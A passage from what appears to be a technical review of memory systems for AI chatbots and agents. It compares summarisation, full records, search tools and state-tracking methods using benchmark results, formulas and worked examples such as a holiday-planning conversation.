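| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four models reached their best score by step 128 and did worse by the end. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points above its no-memory score, although according to the paper's table caption every model fell to its no-memory level or below. The declines may look larger than they are, because ten points is only five puzzles and the best of several scores is likely to include some luck. Comparing each model's final score with its no-memory score is fairer, and by that measure two models ended up worse off, one was unchanged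 and one improved.

Each of the seven published memory systems in the study declined from its peak in at least one setting. ACE, which adds entries to a playbook, lost 50 points on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 with Claude Sonnet 5. Since ACE mostly leaves old entries unchanged, rewriting can't be the only cause of such declines.

The length of the context was not the main cause either, since adding up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered scores by less than four points. The lessons themselves were often faulty. The model merged advice about different kinds of task, dropped the conditions under which advice applied, or tied it too closely to the examples it had just seen. Part of the damage could be reversed when the lessons were used. A prompt that treated them as tentative hints raised the score from one damaged memory from 47.9 to 66.3.

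These memories contained lessons for solving tasks rather than summaries of dialogue. A lesson has to generalise from several cases, so a model can easily make it too broad. A summary mostly records particular facts, such as an allergy or a budget, and may be easier to copy correctly. So the percentages don't carry over to chatbots. But a system that rewrites a summary also builds each version on the last, and MIRROR's narrative includes advice on how to respond as well as facts.

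### Twelve facts and repeated compaction

Colaco and Lahjouji tested the recall of facts more directly. They predicted that errors would grow faster than the number of compactions in a system that discarded the original text, and stay level in one that could look things up.

In the experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, read a long document in chunks and then had to recall twelve facts from it. In one version, the model periodically replaced its notes with a new summary, and the researchers varied how often it did this. In the other, the system kept every chunk in an archive and fetched the relevant one for each question.

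Recall stayed at about 95% with the archive but was between 33% and 56% with summaries, and was lowest when compaction was most frequent. Twelve short facts take up only a few lines, so a loss this large probably came from the model writing poor summaries rather than from the information bound.

The results don't show the faster-than-linear growth that Colaco and Lahjouji predicted. They describe the loss as roughly half the facts at every compaction frequency. The share of forgotten facts ranged from 44% to 67%, so the highest share was only about one and a half times the lowest. If the number of compactions at least doubled between those two results, it grew faster than forgetting did.

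Under the survival formula, each rewrite also loses fewer facts than the one before, because fewer remain to lose. With p = 0.9, the system has lost 10% of the facts after one rewrite, 19% after two and 65% after ten. Losses would accelerate only if later rewrites removed a larger share of the remaining facts, perhaps because false statements led the model to discard true ones.

The experiment shows a large advantage for keeping the original text, but the archive held the whole document, so the comparison didn't use equal storage. A stronger model would probably also write much better summaries.

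### Changes in timing and certainty

Rewriting a memory can distort a fact without removing it. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that two systems had written from long conversations. They found no adequate support for about a fifth of the memories, even after searching more of the earlier conversation. In one case, Sharon Brown hoped to establish a sports academy, but the stored memory described her as already building it. The memory also turned a general remark about her supportive friends into a claim that they supported this project.

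They then tracked memories through repeated rounds of extraction and rewriting, and counted changes in an event's timing and in whether it was planned, was uncertain or had already happened.

| Memories with the change (%) | Timing, at first | Timing, by round 4 | Certainty, at first | Certainty, by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4 | 69.7 | 15.8 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.0 | 91.1 | 12.0 | 92.6 |

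Liu and Zhao call these increases descriptive rather than causal. The set of memories, the settings of the model that wrote them and the amount of cited evidence also changed between rounds, so the figures can't give a value for ε, the error each rewrite adds.

Asking a model to check each memory before storing it did not reliably prevent such errors. Across three models and three ways of checking, the models accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories. More detailed checks could also make a model reject valid memories. When Gemma had to confirm four additional true statements along with each memory, the share of valid memories it accepted fell from 93% to 3%.

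When questions were designed to depend on a remembered detail, distorting that detail raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. Removing a memory that a question required raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. These figures show how heavily the models relied on their memory, but they do not measure how often such errors would matter in an ordinary chat.

### When a correction has nothing to work on

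A user's objection to a mistake may not help if the system has discarded the original information. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, shows why with an example. Someone buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. A false remark gives the pens subtotal as $27, so the model calculates a total of $55. A new session then begins with only a short note from the old one, and the user says the pens subtotal is wrong without giving the right figure.

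When the note contained the list of purchases, Llama 3.1 8B recovered the right total in 99% of cases and Grok 4.3 in all of them. Neither model ever recovered it from a note with only the wrong total, even with irrelevant text added to make the note as long as the list. A stronger model can't solve this problem, because many different sets of purchases could add up to $55.

The wrong total could also be worse than no memory. With an empty note, Grok and Llama both declined to answer. With the wrong total in the note, Grok gave a wrong answer in 57% of cases and Llama in 17%. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined either way when the software allowed it. When they had to enter a number, they repeated the old total in 72 to 100% of cases.

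Kwon found the same pattern in real dialogues about bookings. The user had stated a time, and a false confirmation then gave a different one. When the note kept only the false confirmation, no model recovered the right time. When the note kept the user's words, Llama recovered it in 46% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 97%.

A user can still repair the memory by supplying the missing information. In the shopping test, Llama and Sonnet always accepted the correct total when the user provided it. Opus accepted it in only 22% of cases and otherwise declined to answer. In the holiday conversation, telling the chatbot that it has the allergy wrong might not help much if its summary contains only the word "mild". The user would have to say again that the allergy is severe.

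Kwon also tested how one mistake carries forward when each memory feeds into the next. Each model kept a running total of eight purchases, passing a 200-character note from step to step. Kwon introduced a false subtotal at the first step. When the notes kept conclusions and dropped the purchases, Llama got an average of 7.3 of its eight totals wrong, and Sonnet got 7.0 wrong. Pointing out the error at the end never led to the right answer. Without the false subtotal, neither model made any mistakes.

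Both ε and c in the error equation were zero, so rewriting added no errors but could not remove the existing one. Keeping the list of purchases helped only while it fit within 200 characters. After four purchases, Llama could correct the total in 75% of cases and Sonnet in 69%. After eight, the list was too long, and neither model could correct the total.

### Removing what is out of date

Rewriting can also remove statements that have become false, such as the old budget in the holiday conversation, an advantage that these tests mostly leave out. A memory that only adds text keeps every version of a fact, and *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) explains why the current one gets harder to find with each revision. All the versions are equally relevant to a question about the fact, so a search that ranks them by relevance can't identify the newest. A merged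 memory keeps only the newest version, provided the merge is correct.

The puzzle experiments support part of this argument. Letting the model delete whole lessons, but not reword them, raised the score from 50.0 to 64.0, so removing old material helped even though rewording it did harm.

Old statements can also reappear after they have been replaced. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested 130 cases in which a system received an old value, then its replacement, and then the old value again, as might happen when an agent rereads an outdated document. In these cases, the correct value was still the replacement.

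| How the system chose a value | Correct (%) | Outdated answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | 53.1 | 46.9 |
| Most recent statement | 6.9 | 73.9 |
| Tracking changes over time | 10.8 | 88.5 |
| Tracking changes, with a block on replaced values | 97.7 | 0.8 |

The block prevents a value from becoming current again just because it reappears, and it does this without deleting anything. But it would fail if the user really did change her mind and return to a budget of 900 euros. The words could be identical in both cases, so the system would have to distinguish a repeat from an old document from a new decision. A model rewriting a summary would face the same ambiguity.

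An accumulating memory can also label its entries to show their order. *MoM* (2026) describes a test in which later statements revise earlier facts, at three lengths of history. Mem0 can update and delete its entries, but this did not ensure that it replaced the right ones. It gave outdated answers in 44 to 59% of the cases where the researchers could identify them. A store of the original facts did so in 11 to 38% of cases, and adding order labels reduced this to about 6% at every length.

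Deletion becomes a problem when the update is wrong. In another test from *MoM*, an erroneous update replaced a correct value, and a later message withdrew the update without repeating the original value. Wherever the system had made the wrong update, it always restored the original value if it had kept it, and never did if it had deleted it. Another system, Graphiti, kept the original values but marked them invalid, and it also restored none of them because it had no operation for making a value valid again.

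## Tests of coherence across turns

A model can fail to use the right fact in its reply even when its memory contains it. Researchers therefore measure coherence across turns by scoring whether replies agree with the facts, constraints and decisions of earlier turns.

### CuRaTe

Alberts, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *CURATe*, wrote the dialogues that Hsing used to test MIRROR. Each one has five turns:

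- **Turn 1.** The user states four personal facts. The first matters for safety. It is a severe allergy, a severe phobia, a physical limitation such as blindness, or a trauma. The other three are harmless details, such as an interest in marine biology.
- **Turns 2 to 4.** The user asks trivia questions and, in most scenarios, mentions what some other people like.
- **Turn 5.** The user asks, with some excitement, about an activity that puts the first fact at stake.

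The five scenarios differ only in the other people they include. The first has none. The second, third and fourth include one, two and three people respectively who want exactly what would endanger the user, such as a partner who loves Pad Thai when the user is allergic to peanuts. The fifth has three people with unrelated preferences. Each scenario has 337 dialogues, for a total of 1,685.

Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, judges the last reply, given only the safety fact and the request. To pass, the reply must mention the fact and take it into account, but it need not advise against the activity. A general warning is not enough, so if a user with a lung disease asks about climbing Kilimanjaro, advice to get fit first does not pass. The judge also came first, with 88.4%, among the ten models that Alberts and colleagues tested, so it may have favoured its own way of answering.

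Most of the failures had little to do with forgetting. On average, the ten models passed 75.1% of the dialogues in the first scenario, about 53% when one other person wanted the activity, and 43.2% when three others did. They generally did much better with three people whose preferences were unrelated, so conflicting preferences were a bigger problem than the extra text.

In the third scenario, adding a sentence to the final request that asked the model to consider the user's personal risks, sensitivities and constraints removed most of the failures. Six models averaged 47.8% without the sentence and 94.6% with it. Telling them to be helpful and harmless raised the average only to 51.5%. The safety fact was in the context in every case, and the models mainly needed a prompt to look for it. A developer could easily add such a sentence to the standing instructions, but Hsing did not compare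 MIRROR with this fix. The sentence might help less in ordinary conversation, where the fact that matters could be a budget or a deadline rather than a danger.

### MIRROR's results

Hsing ran the test on seven models from 2024 and 2025, with and without MIRROR. Ablation runs, with part of the system removed, used either the Manager's three threads or the Controller's rewritten narrative.

| Passes (%) | Plain model | Full MIRROR | Narrative only | Threads only |
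|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 91 | 83 | 79 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 72 | 90 | 89 | 83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 | 85 | 84 | 79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75 | 82 | 87 | 78 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 65 | 82 | 75 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 80 | 75 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 78 | 71 | 72 |
| Average | 69 | 84 | 81 | 75 |

The narrative alone gave 78% of the full system's improvement, and the threads alone gave 43%. These gains overlap, as expected if both components work by drawing attention to the same fact.

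These ablations nearly compare the two kinds of memory, because the Manager adds its threads to a growing list while the Controller rewrites a single text. But Hsing does not say what each reduced version received as input, and the published code comes with instructions for running the plain models and full MIRROR, but not the ablations. In the full system, the Controller receives the threads instead of the transcript. Without the Manager there are no threads, so the Controller presumably received the transcript. The gap between 75% and 81% could therefore come from the different inputs as much as from rewriting.

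The different inputs might also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet did 5 points better without the threads. Hsing suggests that some larger models may already have enough internal complexity to need only one component. Or Claude may have summarised the conversation well when it could read it directly, and lost information when it had to work from a few sentences of notes. If each score covers all 1,685 dialogues, chance would typically move it by about 1 point. The 5-point difference is therefore probably real, but the single point that the threads added for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium 3 may not be.

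Hsing also compared MIRROR with extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it replies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75% without it, 77% with it and 82% with MIRROR. MIRROR's advantage may come less from when the model reasons than from what it reasons about. The Controller's instructions call for the most important facts and any potential pitfalls, much like the sentence that Alberts and colleagues added to the request. Reasoning models can also do well on this test unaided. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 85.5% in the original study.

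That score and the 88.4% for plain Llama 3.1 405B are both above MIRROR's average, although Hsing calls the results for open models "unprecedented". The two studies seem comparable because their scores for plain Gemini 1.5 Pro agree, at 74% in the first scenario and 32% in the fourth. Of the seven models with MIRROR, only Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Medium 3 scored higher than plain Llama 3.1 405B.

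The code repository, which uses an earlier title for the work, gives the same scores as *Through the Looking Glass*. The percentage improvements differ because Hsing calculated them in two ways. Gemini's rise from 51% to 78% is an improvement of 53% in the repository and 66% in the papers, which average the relative gains from the five scenarios. The largest of those gains, 156%, is a rise from 32% to 82%.

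### Where MIRROR helped

*Through the Looking Glass* presents MIRROR as a test of theories of access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and for controlling behaviour. Hsing argues there that the gains are concentrated in scenarios with social pressure, as those theories predict. Averaging the scores of the seven models gives weak support for this:

| Scenario | Plain models (%) | MIRROR (%) | Gain (points) |
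|---|---|---|---|
| 1: user only | 71 | 85 | 14 |
| 2: one person in conflict | 70 | 87 | 17 |
| 3: two people in conflict | 74 | 84 | 10 |
| 4: three people in conflict | 68 | 87 | 19 |
| 5: three people, no conflict | 60 | 76 | 16 |

The average gain from MIRROR was 15.7 points in the three scenarios with a conflict and 15.2 in the other two. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did very badly without MIRROR, accounts for more than a third of the gain in the conflict scenarios. Among the other six models, the average gain was about 12 points with a conflict and 16 without.

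Four of the plain models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better when one other person wanted the dangerous activity than when nobody else was involved. This is the reverse of what Alberts and colleagues found for their models on average. The scoring may be partly responsible. In the original study, ambiguous replies were most common in the first and fifth scenarios, and most of those gave general safety advice without mentioning the user's condition. If the newer models gave similar advice, part of MIRROR's gain there could come from replies that named the condition rather than from safer ones.

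CuRaTe can't show how MIRROR would perform in a long conversation, because all five turns were still in the context alongside the narrative. Hsing considered 47 tests and chose CuRaTe because it matched the failures that MIRROR was meant to prevent. Hsing rejected the GoodAI LTM Benchmark, which uses very long conversations, partly because it focuses on finding stored information, but a comparison of memory systems would need to test that. Hsing also didn't run a trace-accumulating system for comparison.

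### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Two widely used tests cover long histories. LoCoMo consists of conversations between two people over many sessions, with questions about what they said and when. LongMemEval uses chats between a user and an assistant, with some questions about facts that changed and others whose answers aren't in the history, where the right response is to say so. LongMemEval-S, the smaller version, has about 115,000 tokens of history per question. These histories and LoCoMo's dialogues fit easily into a million-token window, so researchers can compare any memory method with giving the model the full transcript.

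An ideal experiment would ask one model the same questions with the full transcript, with a running summary, and with passages retrieved by search. The experiments described earlier each cover part of this comparison. MemGPT's search far outperformed a summary, and in the ContextFact study the full transcript outperformed seven memory systems on simple questions. These results suggest that a summary is the weakest choice for recalling details as long as the transcript fits in the context window. Since they come from different models and questions, they can't show how much the three methods would differ on a current model.

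Summaries can still improve conversation, as they did in the 2023 experiments on recursive summarisation. Human raters in those experiments judged ordinary replies, where a missing detail often doesn't matter, whereas LoCoMo and LongMemEval test recall of details directly.

Both tests also leave the history unchanged whatever the model answers. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Organization*, contrast this with agent tasks, where each action changes what the agent can do next. An agent that gets each of ten dependent purchases right 95% of the time completes the whole series only about 60% of the time, while the same accuracy on ten separate questions gives an average score of 95%.

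### Raw history, compression and an explicit state

An agent doesn't necessarily need to know everything that has happened, as long as it knows how things stand now. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, tested this idea with a system called PoS, short for Progression of States. At each step, the agent chooses its action from a structured description with four parts:

- the relevant objects, their current condition and how they relate to each other
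- the goal
- what the agent still needs to find out
- what it still needs to do

After each action, the agent drafts an update. A separate call to the same model checks the draft for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims the evidence doesn't support. The agent then revises the draft before using it.

PoS also checks whether the agent is stuck. Over the last few steps, let P be the share of open tasks or questions that have stayed open throughout, S the share of steps without progress, and R the rate at which the relevant part of the world returns to an earlier state. The health score is

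H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

PoS calculates this separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses the lower result as H. If three of four tasks stay open and four of five steps bring no progress, H is at most 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. When H falls to a set threshold, the software adds an instruction suited to the problem, such as one to stop repeating a cycle of actions.

Luo and colleagues compared PoS with several other kinds of memory on LOCA-Bench, a set of agent tasks whose environment descriptions range from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The raw-history agent received everything it had done and seen. ACON summarises the history whenever it passes a threshold. HiAgent organises past work by subgoal, and PACE keeps more detail about steps that it predicts will matter next. LongHorizon-Harness keeps an audited record of requirements, files and facts.

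| Tasks completed, all lengths (%) | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 43.6 | 69.7 | 62.9 |
| ACON | 49.9 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| HiAgent | 24.6 | 49.5 | 45.9 |
| PACE | 17.3 | 41.5 | 38.3 |
| LongHorizon-Harness | 52.6 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| PoS | 56.4 | 74.3 | 70.9 |
| PoS without the consistency check | 44.6 | 67.4 | 62.7 |

Success generally fell as the descriptions got longer. At the longer lengths, it fell more gradually with ACON than with raw history, probably because the history contained more redundant text for ACON to remove. PoS stayed roughly level between 96,000 and 256,000 tokens. At 256,000, it led the best alternative by 10.7 to 16 points, depending on the model, compared with 3 to 5 points over all lengths. An explicit state therefore seems to matter most when there is a lot to read. The percentages are consistent with 75 tasks at each length, which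 would make the smallest lead at 256,000 tokens eight tasks.

The last row of the table shows that without the consistency check, PoS did about as well as raw history, and slightly worse with two of the three models. It still had the structured state and the method for getting unstuck, but errors in the state could pass unnoticed from one update to the next. In the error equation from the previous section, the check raises c, the share of wrong statements that each rewrite corrects, and MIRROR has no comparable step.

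The check takes a lot of computation. Luo and colleagues tested PoS with Qwen3.7-Plus on RCA-100, a test of diagnosing faults in software systems. The part of PoS that chooses actions used 21% fewer tokens than the raw-history agent, but PoS used five times as many in total, including those for writing and checking the state. PoS reached 38.8% accuracy, compared with 24.3% for the raw-history agent. The raw-history agent had no similar token allowance for checking its work, so some of the difference may come from the extra computation.

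Compression did not always help. On ClinDiag, a set of medical cases that an agent must investigate, Kimi-K3 scored 49.2% with raw history and 38.6% with ACON. With GLM-5.3, PoS scored higher than raw history on those cases, but ACON, HiAgent, PACE and LongHorizon-Harness did not.

### MAGE and full context

Chen and colleagues' system, MAGE, keeps the full history but shows the agent only part of it. It arranges the agent's work as a two-layer tree, with every action and result in the lower layer and a summary of each completed subgoal in the upper layer. The agent's context includes the summaries leading to its current position, the full record of steps since the last summary, and hints from earlier attempts.

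Four operations update the tree. Grow adds each new step. Compress writes a summary when the agent completes a subgoal, or when the recent record gets too long. Maintain checks the summary against the task and the steps it covers. If it finds a mistake, Revise returns to an earlier point and starts a new branch, leaving the failed attempt in the tree but removing it from the agent's current path.

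Chen and colleagues tested MAGE on MemoryArena, which includes shopping tasks where each purchase restricts the later ones. MAGE's average success rate was 7.8 to 20.4 points higher than those of the comparison systems. It also outperformed the full-context agent while using 55.1% fewer tokens. Many of the competing memory systems did worse than the full-context agent despite using many tokens.

Two of the other systems failed on a shopping task in which the fourth product contained the word "gold", making it compatible with a wedding theme but not a unicorn theme. HippoRAG, which searches a network of linked facts, found only the second product. MemoryOS, which stores memories at several levels, found the agent's search for the fourth product but not the item it finally bought. Both failures led the agent to choose the unicorn theme. In another task, SimpleMem retrieved traces from correct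 and incorrect attempts together, and the agent broke a rule about which products to avoid.

These systems search for text that resembles the current question, so they can miss a past purchase that restricts the next one without resembling it. MAGE avoids this problem by including every summary on the current path, but its context still grows, though more slowly than a full transcript would. If each of m completed subgoals leaves a summary of s tokens, the summaries take up m × s tokens.

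### Why conversation may need a different memory

The theory behind PoS gives a reason to discard history in some tasks. Let h_t be everything an agent has done and seen up to step t, and s_t the state of the world, which the agent may not be able to observe fully. Its belief state is

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

A belief state is the probability of each possible state, given the history. In the standard mathematical model of tasks where an agent can't observe the state directly, an agent with the exact belief state can choose its next action as well as one with the full history. It can also calculate the next belief state from the current one, its latest action and what it then observes, without going back to earlier steps. In principle, an agent could therefore need only a rewritten memory.

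A language model can only approximate that belief state, which is why the consistency check is important in PoS. An agent can often correct the approximation by looking again, for instance to see whether the microwave is open, but a chatbot that has forgotten a user's allergy has to ask the user, and it may not know that it needs to.

The theory also assumes a fixed goal, which determines what the state must include. A shopping agent can forget how it found a product as long as it remembers what it bought and which restrictions apply. A conversation has no such fixed goal, because the user can ask about earlier turns. In the holiday conversation, the chatbot needs to know only the current budget of 1,100 euros when choosing a restaurant. But if the user asks how much she originally planned to spend, it needs the old figure too.

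## Small working contexts backed by a full record

A system can keep both the current budget and the old one. It can put the current figure in a short summary that the model reads on every turn, and the old figure in a record that the model opens only when necessary. This keeps the context within a fixed limit while the record grows with the conversation.

Suppose the holidaymaker asks at turn 60 how much she originally planned to spend. By then the software has removed the early turns from the context but kept a copy.

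1. **Summary.** The context contains the line "Lisbon in October, budget now 1,100 euros; original request in record 1".
2. **Pointer.** The old figure is missing, but the word "now" suggests that there was one, and the line gives a place to look. The model asks for record 1.
3. **Original passage.** The software adds the user's first message to the context, word for word, including the 900 euros.
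4. **Reply.** The model answers. The software can later remove the passage from the context again, because the record still holds it.

MemGPT is an early example of this kind of reversible memory. The newer systems differ mainly in how the model retrieves information from the record.

### An index inside the summary

In *MEMEX(RL)*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe Memex, a system that puts the pointers to stored material in the summary itself. Memex gives an agent two extra commands. The first saves selected material under labels in an external store and replaces the working context with a summary. This summary consists of a short account of progress and a list of the labels, each with a description. The second command fetches the material stored under a given label.

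In one example, an agent is fixing a bug in a mathematics program. Six rounds of reasoning and tool output take up about 5,400 tokens, and the agent replaces them with a summary of about 300. One label points to lines 140 to 206 of a file, with a note that they contain the inconsistency behind the bug. If the agent needs the exact code, it can fetch those lines without searching for them again.

The agent can write the text to be stored itself or have the software copy an existing passage. For a copy, the agent gives a few words from the beginning, middle and end of the passage, and the software finds the match and saves it unchanged. This avoids copying errors and saves the agent from writing the passage out again.

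Let S be the maximum length of the summary, B the largest number of blocks the agent fetches at one step, and L the maximum length of a block. Then

working context ≤ S + B × L

With a 300-token summary and at most three fetched blocks of 1,100 tokens each, the limit is 3,600 tokens, no matter how long the full history becomes. The real context is larger because the formula leaves out new reasoning and tool outputs, which build up until the agent next compresses its context.

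Wang and colleagues also prove that such an agent can do as well as one with the full history if the summary and at most B stored blocks contain everything relevant to the next decision. That condition is hard to meet, and the proof doesn't show that a trained model will meet it.

Memex was tested on a harder version of ALFWorld, the set of household tasks that Reflexion used. The agent could look around the room only once, and the software cut every summary to 300 tokens, so the agent had to store the names of objects and fetch them later. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 24% to 86% and reduced its largest working context from about 16,900 tokens to 9,600. After training, the agent compressed its context about half as often and fetched stored material six or seven times per task, up from about once.

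These results show that a model can learn to use an index, but not that an index beats an ordinary summary, because the researchers compared the same system before and after training, on a task they had altered to require fetching. Memex's store also contains only what the agent saved, not a full record, so any detail left out of both the summary and the store is lost.

### Rebuilding the context from files

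*InfiAgent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that keeps its memory in ordinary files, such as plans, notes and partial results. At each step, the software builds a new context from a snapshot of these files and the agent's last ten actions. To read a long document, the agent sends a question to a separate model call, which reads the document and returns only the answer.

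The researchers gave agents a list of 80 academic papers to read, summarise and rate for relevance. They counted the papers that an agent summarised from their actual content.

| Average papers covered, out of 80 | InfiAgent | Without files, using a compressed context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.1 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0 | 27.7 |

The differences are large, but the task suits this design unusually well because an agent working through a list mainly needs to know which items it has finished, and a file can record that exactly. The test also measured how many papers the agent covered rather than how good the summaries were.

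Memex keeps every passage the agent saves, whereas InfiAgent's files describe the current state of the work, and the agent can change or delete them. If the agent overwrites the 900 euros with 1,100, the old figure is lost unless another file still has it. In this respect InfiAgent resembles PoS, which also works from a description of the current state. The number of files can also grow, so the context stays bounded only if the snapshot stays short.

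### A text log and a search tool

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) tests a simpler kind of record. Its system, GrepMem, adds every message, tool call, tool output and summary to a plain text file and never removes anything. When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from the original task and that summary. From then on, it can also search the file.

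The search tool is modelled on grep, a command that finds lines of text matching a pattern. For example, the pattern "budget|euros" matches every line that contains either word. The tool returns ten matches at a time, oldest first, each with a line of surrounding text and a label showing where it came from. It can also just count the matches. The system needs no second model or prebuilt index.

The researchers trained the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, separately under five strategies, with the same training method and a window of 32,768 tokens. They then tested it on several tasks:

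- **BCP-Multi** gives the model three difficult research questions at once, which it must answer by searching 100,000 documents.
- **ContextBench** feeds it up to 968,000 tokens of records and then asks for exact values, or for particular entries and counts from service logs.
- **AMA-Bench** asks about the recorded history of another agent. In the version shown here, the questions come after the model has read the history.

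| Accuracy (%) | BCP-Multi, before training | BCP-Multi, after | ContextBench values, after | ContextBench logs, after | AMA-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, stop when full | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
| Hide old tool outputs | 18.6 | 34.8 | 20.7 | 6.6 | 44.9 |
| Summarise | 45.2 | 38.1 | 13.9 | 6.6 | 45.2 |
| MemGPT-style memory | 34.4 | 39.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 | 45.4 |
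| GrepMem | 40.9 | 46.9 | 97.4 | 95.3 | 46.1 |

The ContextBench results are the strongest evidence for keeping a full record. GrepMem scored 95 to 97%, while the two methods that discard information scored at most 21%. The task resembles the earlier example of remembering hundreds of booking numbers, where no short summary can hold every possible answer. Training on similar material contributed to GrepMem's score on the logs. Before that training, it scored 75% on the logs but already scored 94% on exact values.

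MemGPT-style memory did slightly better than GrepMem on exact values, so the advantage there comes from having a searchable record, not from grep itself. GrepMem could count matching lines, which probably helped on the logs. The MemGPT-style tool could report only how many messages contained a word, and one message could contain many log lines.

The 8.8-point lead over summarising on BCP-Multi is less convincing because training made the summarising model worse. Before training, that model scored 45.2%, only 1.7 points below GrepMem's final result, and it still scored 42.9% at the checkpoint just before the one in the table. Without training, GrepMem did worse than summarising on this task, perhaps because the model had not yet learned when to search.

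On AMA-Bench, the full record made no clear difference. GrepMem scored 0.9 points higher than summarising but used 2.3 times as many tokens. Many of the benchmark's questions concern causes and changes of state, which a summary can preserve. On ContextBench, GrepMem used only 19% more tokens than summarising, and less than a third as many as the MemGPT-style memory. A full record is therefore most useful for exact details, and searching it can waste tokens when the summary is good enough.

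### When people use different words

Exact search suits computer records because names and numbers stay the same. *Harness Engineering* found that the eleven coding agents it covered used text search and similar methods to find code, and none used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so embedding search can match passages that share no words.

People are less consistent in their wording. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant for personal memories, gives the example of a user who asks about "tablets" when the record says "medicine", so a word search finds nothing. Searching by meaning can miss exact terms. In *CALMem* (2026), it succeeded only about 5% of the time when the user gave just a ticket number, compared with about 55% when the user described what the ticket was about.

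When a keyword search fails because the log uses different words, a model can often succeed by trying new keywords. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model searched unedited chat logs up to four times, changing its keywords based on what it found. The search tool also returned the turns around each match and skipped sessions it had already shown. With this method, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 93.2% of 50 questions from LongMemEval-S and 89.3% of 15 questions with histories of about 500,000 tokens. With only one search, it scored 84.7% and 68.9%. Neither replacing word search with embeddings nor combining the two improved the results, though 15 questions are too few to detect a small difference.

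*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared word search with embedding search on 116 LongMemEval questions. Word search scored higher with all ten combinations of model and program when the results went straight into the context. However, one of the programs always gave the model 15 passages found with embeddings before it began, even in the word search tests. Scores also depended on how the model received the results. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, scored 93.1% when they went straight into the context and 55.2% when the program put them in a file that the model had to open.

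A search can also return the right passage far down a long list of matches. Derehag, Calva and Ghiurau (2026), in *SmartSearch*, analysed 1,317 LoCoMo questions for which some search could find the evidence, and exact word matching was enough for 98.9% of them. But a typical search returned hundreds of passages, and the first relevant one ranked 195th on average. After a small model sorted the results by relevance, the first relevant passage ranked eighth on average. In the holiday conversation, a search for "Lisbon" would have the same problem, because the word appears in many turns.

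Real conversations look harder than these tests. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion. In a random sample of the users' messages, only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current thread. When a message did, the oldest message it needed was typically more than 2,000 messages back. For these distant cases, a single keyword search put a needed message among its top five results 24.8% of the time.

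Part of the gap comes from how researchers write tests. Behnam and colleagues point out that a question written for a test shares more words with its evidence than an ordinary chat message does. "What was my original budget?" is easier to turn into a search than "could we stretch to Bangkok after all?" The comparison is somewhat unfair, because their keyword search had only one attempt and they reworded every message to protect users' privacy. Nobody has yet shown that repeated searching works as well on real chats as it does on LongMemEval.

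In *GroupMemBench* (2026), a test using group conversations, keyword search beat four of five memory systems. But when group members used different terms for the same thing, models often answered incorrectly even after finding the right message.

### Shortening without rewriting

A system can also avoid drift without keeping a full record. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, describe a method for coding agents that cuts old text but never rephrases it. When the context reaches a threshold, the software applies fixed rules:

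- It keeps the standing instructions, the original task and the most recent turns in full.
- It keeps tool outputs of up to 500 characters and drops longer ones.
- It reduces each tool call to the name of the tool and its main settings, such as which file the agent opened.
- It cuts each passage of the agent's reasoning to 300 characters.

The software never compacts text that it has already compacted. At the next threshold, it discards the earlier shortened text and applies the rules only to what the agent has done since. In the notation used for rewriting, let x_t be the new material between one compaction and the next, and let G be the cutting rules. Then

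M_t = G(x_t)

The formula doesn't include M_(t-1), so a mistake in one compaction can't become the input to the next. Information also disappears sooner, because an old fact remains only if the agent mentioned it again in the newer material.

A coding agent can often tolerate this loss because the shortened tool call shows which call to repeat to recover the information. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.6 with a 16,000-token threshold succeeded 61.4% of the time with CliffCompaction and 55.5% with summaries. With the full context, it succeeded 59.2% of the time at about twice the cost of CliffCompaction. On SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, CliffCompaction beat summaries by only 1 to 2 points, so avoiding rewriting does not always help much.

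A conversation has no tool call to repeat. The first message survives, so the peanut allergy would be kept, but the user raised her budget at turn 3. The paper describes user instructions as surviving two compaction periods, although its published algorithm has no rule for keeping later user messages that are no longer recent. Either way, the new budget would eventually be lost while the old one remained.

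### Recalling turns while reasoning

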